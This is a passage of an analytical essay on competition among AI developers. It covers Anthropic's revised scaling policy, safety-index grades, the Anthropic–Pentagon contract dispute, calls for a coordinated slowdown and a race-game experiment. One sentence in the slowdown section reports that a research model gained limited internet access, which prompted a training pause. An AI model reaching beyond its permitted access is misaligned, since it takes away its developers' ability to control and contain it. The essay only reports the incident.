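A leader might also matter before anyone wins, by changing how the others compete. Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier relies partly on the hope of a race to the top, in which one developer's higher standard leads others to match it. As in Alexander's essay, competitors copy whatever gives a rival an advantage, but here the advantage comes from being safer. This works only if someone rewards safety, such as customers who refuse to buy from careless companies or regulators who turn one company's practice into a rule for all. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch mentions research on rising standards, a 2020 policy study by Hunt. The study also found precedent for races to the middle, and Hunt expects competition to work differently in different industries. This makes the hope reasonable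 but leaves open whether AI is an industry in which standards would rise.

A leader could also slow the race by slowing down itself. Larks, commenting on Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), suggests that if one country paused, the other might have less reason to hurry, or might be unable to keep up its pace because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Or it might take a commanding lead, and then have more slack than anyone had before. Shulman accepts that followers would slow down somewhat, but expects the gap to close anyway and much of the slowing to come early, when it does less good. He supports an international agreement but opposes a pause by the United States alone, which he thinks would make the race tighter just as AI becomes dangerous.

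Who leads could also matter because some leaders would provoke less enmity than others. *Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same level of enmity, but a real team's enmity might depend on who is ahead of it. If the trailing team in the earlier example trusted the leader more, and enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader could double its level of safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent. A leader that could credibly promise to share power and profits would therefore be safer, even if it were no better at engineering.

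### Whether developers are trapped at all

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, denies that AI developers are caught in such a trap. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, a factory keeps the profits while its waste harms people downstream. Extinction, however, would also kill an AI company's own engineers and investors. The company wouldn't keep all the benefits of AI either, since people everywhere would gain from higher incomes and new medicines. Barnett draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which society weighs faster growth against a higher chance of extinction and stops when the extra growth no longer justifies the extra risk. He thinks developers already face much of this tradeoff themselves. In his view, they move fast because they estimate the risk to be lower than their critics do, or value the benefits more.

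Shulman replied that each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating, while it keeps the large gains from being ahead. For a company, being ahead could make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with the technology. He noted that OpenAI was founded in large part because Elon Musk feared Google's leadership having power over AGI.

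Small additions can build up to a large risk. As an invented example, suppose several companies each believe the others are already running a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. One adds a percentage point to get ahead. The others now face 11 percent whatever they do, and one of them adds a point to catch up. After ten such steps the risk is 20 percent, and the companies may be no further apart than when they started. This can happen even if every company judges the danger correctly, though Shulman adds that the least worried company will raise the starting level of risk for everyone.

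Barnett conceded that competition gives companies a reason to take somewhat more risk, but doubted that the effect is large. He thinks Musk is unusual, and that most technology executives want ordinary things like profit and market share. He also argued that if developers were trapped, they would lobby for rules to slow everyone down while they kept racing, and as far as he knew in 2025, they weren't lobbying for such rules. The conference remarks by Hassabis and Amodei in January 2026 about a pause that everyone joined are some evidence against him, but much weaker evidence than a lobbying campaign would be.

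The post's author accepted part of Barnett's criticism but offered a counterexample. Two people each have a button. The first press has a 10 percent chance of killing them both, and each press makes the next one 10 percentage points more dangerous. Anyone who presses and survives gets $1 million. The two agree on all the facts, yet each has a reason to press first if they expect the other to press. So a trap doesn't require disagreement about risk, although a real race could easily involve both a trap and disagreement.

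Barnett objects to the Moloch explanation, and he does not think the current pace is clearly too fast. But if his objection is correct, it matters more who leads. Developers who are free to choose their own pace will base it on how large they think the risk is and what they think is worth risking, and developers differ on both.

### Values that competition produces

In a December 2025 talk, Millidge questioned whether competition destroys values. Plankton have competed fiercely for a very long time in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, so it loses some of its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

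Millidge argues that human values came out of the same kind of competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favored affection and loyalty, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas like honor and justice. This nearly reverses Alexander's account, in which art and kindness survive mainly where competition is weak. Millidge thinks creatures free of competitive pressure mostly drift at random and lose abilities without gaining anything we would value. A society of many competing AIs might therefore reinvent something like our morality because it works.

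He says this would fail unless the AIs had roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and memories of how others had behaved. They would also need to be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because simple rules such as "don't steal" are useful to minds that can't work this out. AIs might not meet these conditions. They might merge with one another, or read one another's thoughts so well that they had no use for trust.

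The argument also offers humans little protection. Parties benefit from cooperating when they can help or hurt one another, and people might be unable to do either to a much more capable AI. Millidge suggests connecting human brains to computers so that we can take part, but the technology to do this does not yet exist. His argument also depends on rough equality. If one developer pulled far enough ahead of all the others, it would no longer be under pressure to cooperate, and its own values would again be what mattered.

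## What AI developers have done under competition

If competition overrides what developers want, they should drop promises that put them at a disadvantage when rivals don't match them. Careful companies should come to resemble careless ones, and talk of slowing down together should lead nowhere unless someone can enforce a deal. If the leader's values still matter, the gaps between companies should last, and some companies should keep to their limits even when doing so sets them back significantly. Up to December 2026, developers have treated their promises roughly as the first view predicts, but the differences between companies have lasted better than it predicts.

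### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

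Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for rivals, which became broader over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause.

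The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the company's decision to give up its pledge to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. This is close to the argument of "Meditations on Moloch", except that a competitor is making it about itself. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its pledge in advance, much as Bostrom warned in 2004 that a power might give up its protections before any rival overtook it.

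Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep its existing protections against people seeking help making chemical or biological weapons, to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to publish safety goals, which it may revise. It now lists protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by governments as a recommendation for the industry. If the case for going ahead with a risky model depends heavily on the risk rivals already create, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report.

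An appendix on competitors concerns "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay. The appendix contains no promise to delay in the case that worries people most, a close race against a careless competitor.

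The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves in much the same way, taking as much care as its lead allows. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That month the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's best public model roughly tied Anthropic's. Judging by released models, Anthropic probably lacks the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

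Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives other reasons for the change. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting, so he is defending his own work. He thinks he and others set the old requirements by asking what would make the risk low, without checking whether a company could meet them. The next level required protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do it without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equally disruptive, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that new models fell short of the threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

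He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that its models posed little risk of this kind of harm. More than nine months later, despite much work, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a company that paused in this zone as raising a false alarm. He credits the old policy with one partial success. He believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

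Some of these flaws matter mainly because Anthropic has rivals. If it had none, a safeguard that took years to build would just be a reason to wait, and Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might make sense if the rest of the industry did the same. But even a company without rivals would be tempted to understate a danger if acknowledging it meant stopping work. Competition explains much of the change, though probably not all of it.

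Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies, which he doesn't name, are not far behind the leaders and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That alone proves little, since any player in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of a rival's restraint. But if those companies would also refuse a pause that bound everyone, they are not racing reluctantly, and the race continues partly because of what particular competitors want.

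Other companies have moved in the same direction. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some cited competitors. All four also once banned military uses of their AI and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

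This is good evidence that developers' promises converge, but weaker evidence about their conduct, because nobody knows whether the companies would have kept the promises. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would slow down much because of such a policy. If they are right, the companies were already likely to behave similarly in 2023 and have only become more open about it. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned.

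### Differences in safety grades

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
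| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic kept its C+ while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, so the companies' safety grades moved apart. If competition were making the companies alike, the grades should have converged. The careful companies haven't obviously fallen behind either, since the three with the highest grades also build the strongest public models. This may be because rich companies can afford safety teams, rather than because safety helps them compete, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only reckless companies can win.

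The change over six months deserves little weight. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators (on serious incidents and military use), a ninth company and a new panel member. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Comparisons with the first edition, in 2024, are even harder because it covered only six companies.

The grades also have limits that a steadier method would not remove. They depend mainly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company could get low grades, and the panel could not check whether the companies' reports were true. We also can't infer from a grade for present practice what a company would do with a decisive lead. The gaps between companies are smaller in the area closest to that question, "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds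 human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. In governance, by contrast, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company would keep a limit that could hurt its business. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, the day the new RSP took effect, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. Within one week,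 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, citing its rivals, but kept its limits on military use despite a powerful customer's threat to punish it.

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered it removed within 180 days. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

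OpenAI reached a deal on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares Anthropic's two limits and has a third, against automating high-stakes decisions about people. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in the contract, which forbids the AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that its deal is still safer than Anthropic's earlier one because its models run only in the cloud, it controls the safeguards, and its own cleared staff stay involved. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic and asked it to offer every company the same terms.

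By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* concludes that a company that sets limits on military use will lose its place to one that doesn't.

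In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

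The dispute supports both Critch and his critics. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months, much as different companies fill the same roles each time Critch retells his production web story. But Anthropic held to a limit that others had put in softer terms, and it survived, which a garment factory with no profit margin could not have done. Anthropic's limits are narrower than they may sound. Members of the index's panel criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike that killed schoolchildren in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

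### Attempts to slow down together

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, as Hassabis of Google DeepMind had in January. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them offered to go first. Several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on the same terms, which others could verify. The proposals left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

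The calls became more specific during the year. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

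Matthew Barnett objects that developers caught in a trap would lobby for rules to slow everyone down. At least one leading developer now does, which weakens his objection. But a company might also want rules that protect its lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading firms would shape their industry's rules to suit themselves.

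Competition law may hinder a private agreement, as Critch had suggested. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one.

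Some companies have slowed down on their own, as Anthropic did when it delayed the training run that Zarkesh mentions. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Because the September pause followed a problem of OpenAI's own, it is weak evidence about whether rivals can agree to stop together. It does suggest that a company can stop briefly without losing much ground, since OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic at the front about seven weeks later. A pause of a year or more could set a company back much further.

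A joint slowdown would also require companies to reveal what they are doing, and competition discourages that. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

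Anthropic has lost some trust by calling for restraint while racing. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers also cite the dropped pledge to pause. Within a week, the center counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of both safety researchers and advocates of faster AI development. The criticism doesn't contradict the index, because a company can be the most careful in its industry and still not be careful enough.

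### Why developers might behave alike

Competition may be one reason AI developers behave alike, but companies' public statements can't show how strong its effect is. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a race game and recruited 338 people online to play it in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency.

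A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, when a player was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance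 to about 65 percent.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same analysis implies that being ahead slightly raised their odds of choosing Unsafe again.

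The results apply only loosely to companies. The players had little at stake, no regulators or reputations to think about, and no way to harm anyone but themselves. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The results make it plausible that one company's shortcut encourages another's, but they don't measure how strong that effect is in the AI industry.

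Companies also copy one another for reasons other than fear of losing. Many modeled their safety policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This kind of imitation can raise or lower standards, so the first company to move is unusually influential and its values matter more.

Political pressure explains some of what happened with the military better than competition does. The government pressed several companies for the same terms at the same time. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), an official was confident that the other companies would agree, while people familiar with the talks were less sure. Competition gave the government some of its leverage, because the government could replace a company that refused. But the supply chain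 label was a government punishment that no rival could have imposed.

The companies may also have reached similar conclusions independently. Karnofsky thinks a pledge to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, and OpenAI says it wants the US military to have strong AI. If executives sincerely believe these things, some of their promises might have changed even with less competition.

Anthropic's appendix offers one way to tell these explanations apart. The company says it can't promise to stop alone because less careful rivals would pull ahead. If that is the real reason, it should keep its promise to delay once it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it doesn't slow down then, competition was not the reason it kept going.
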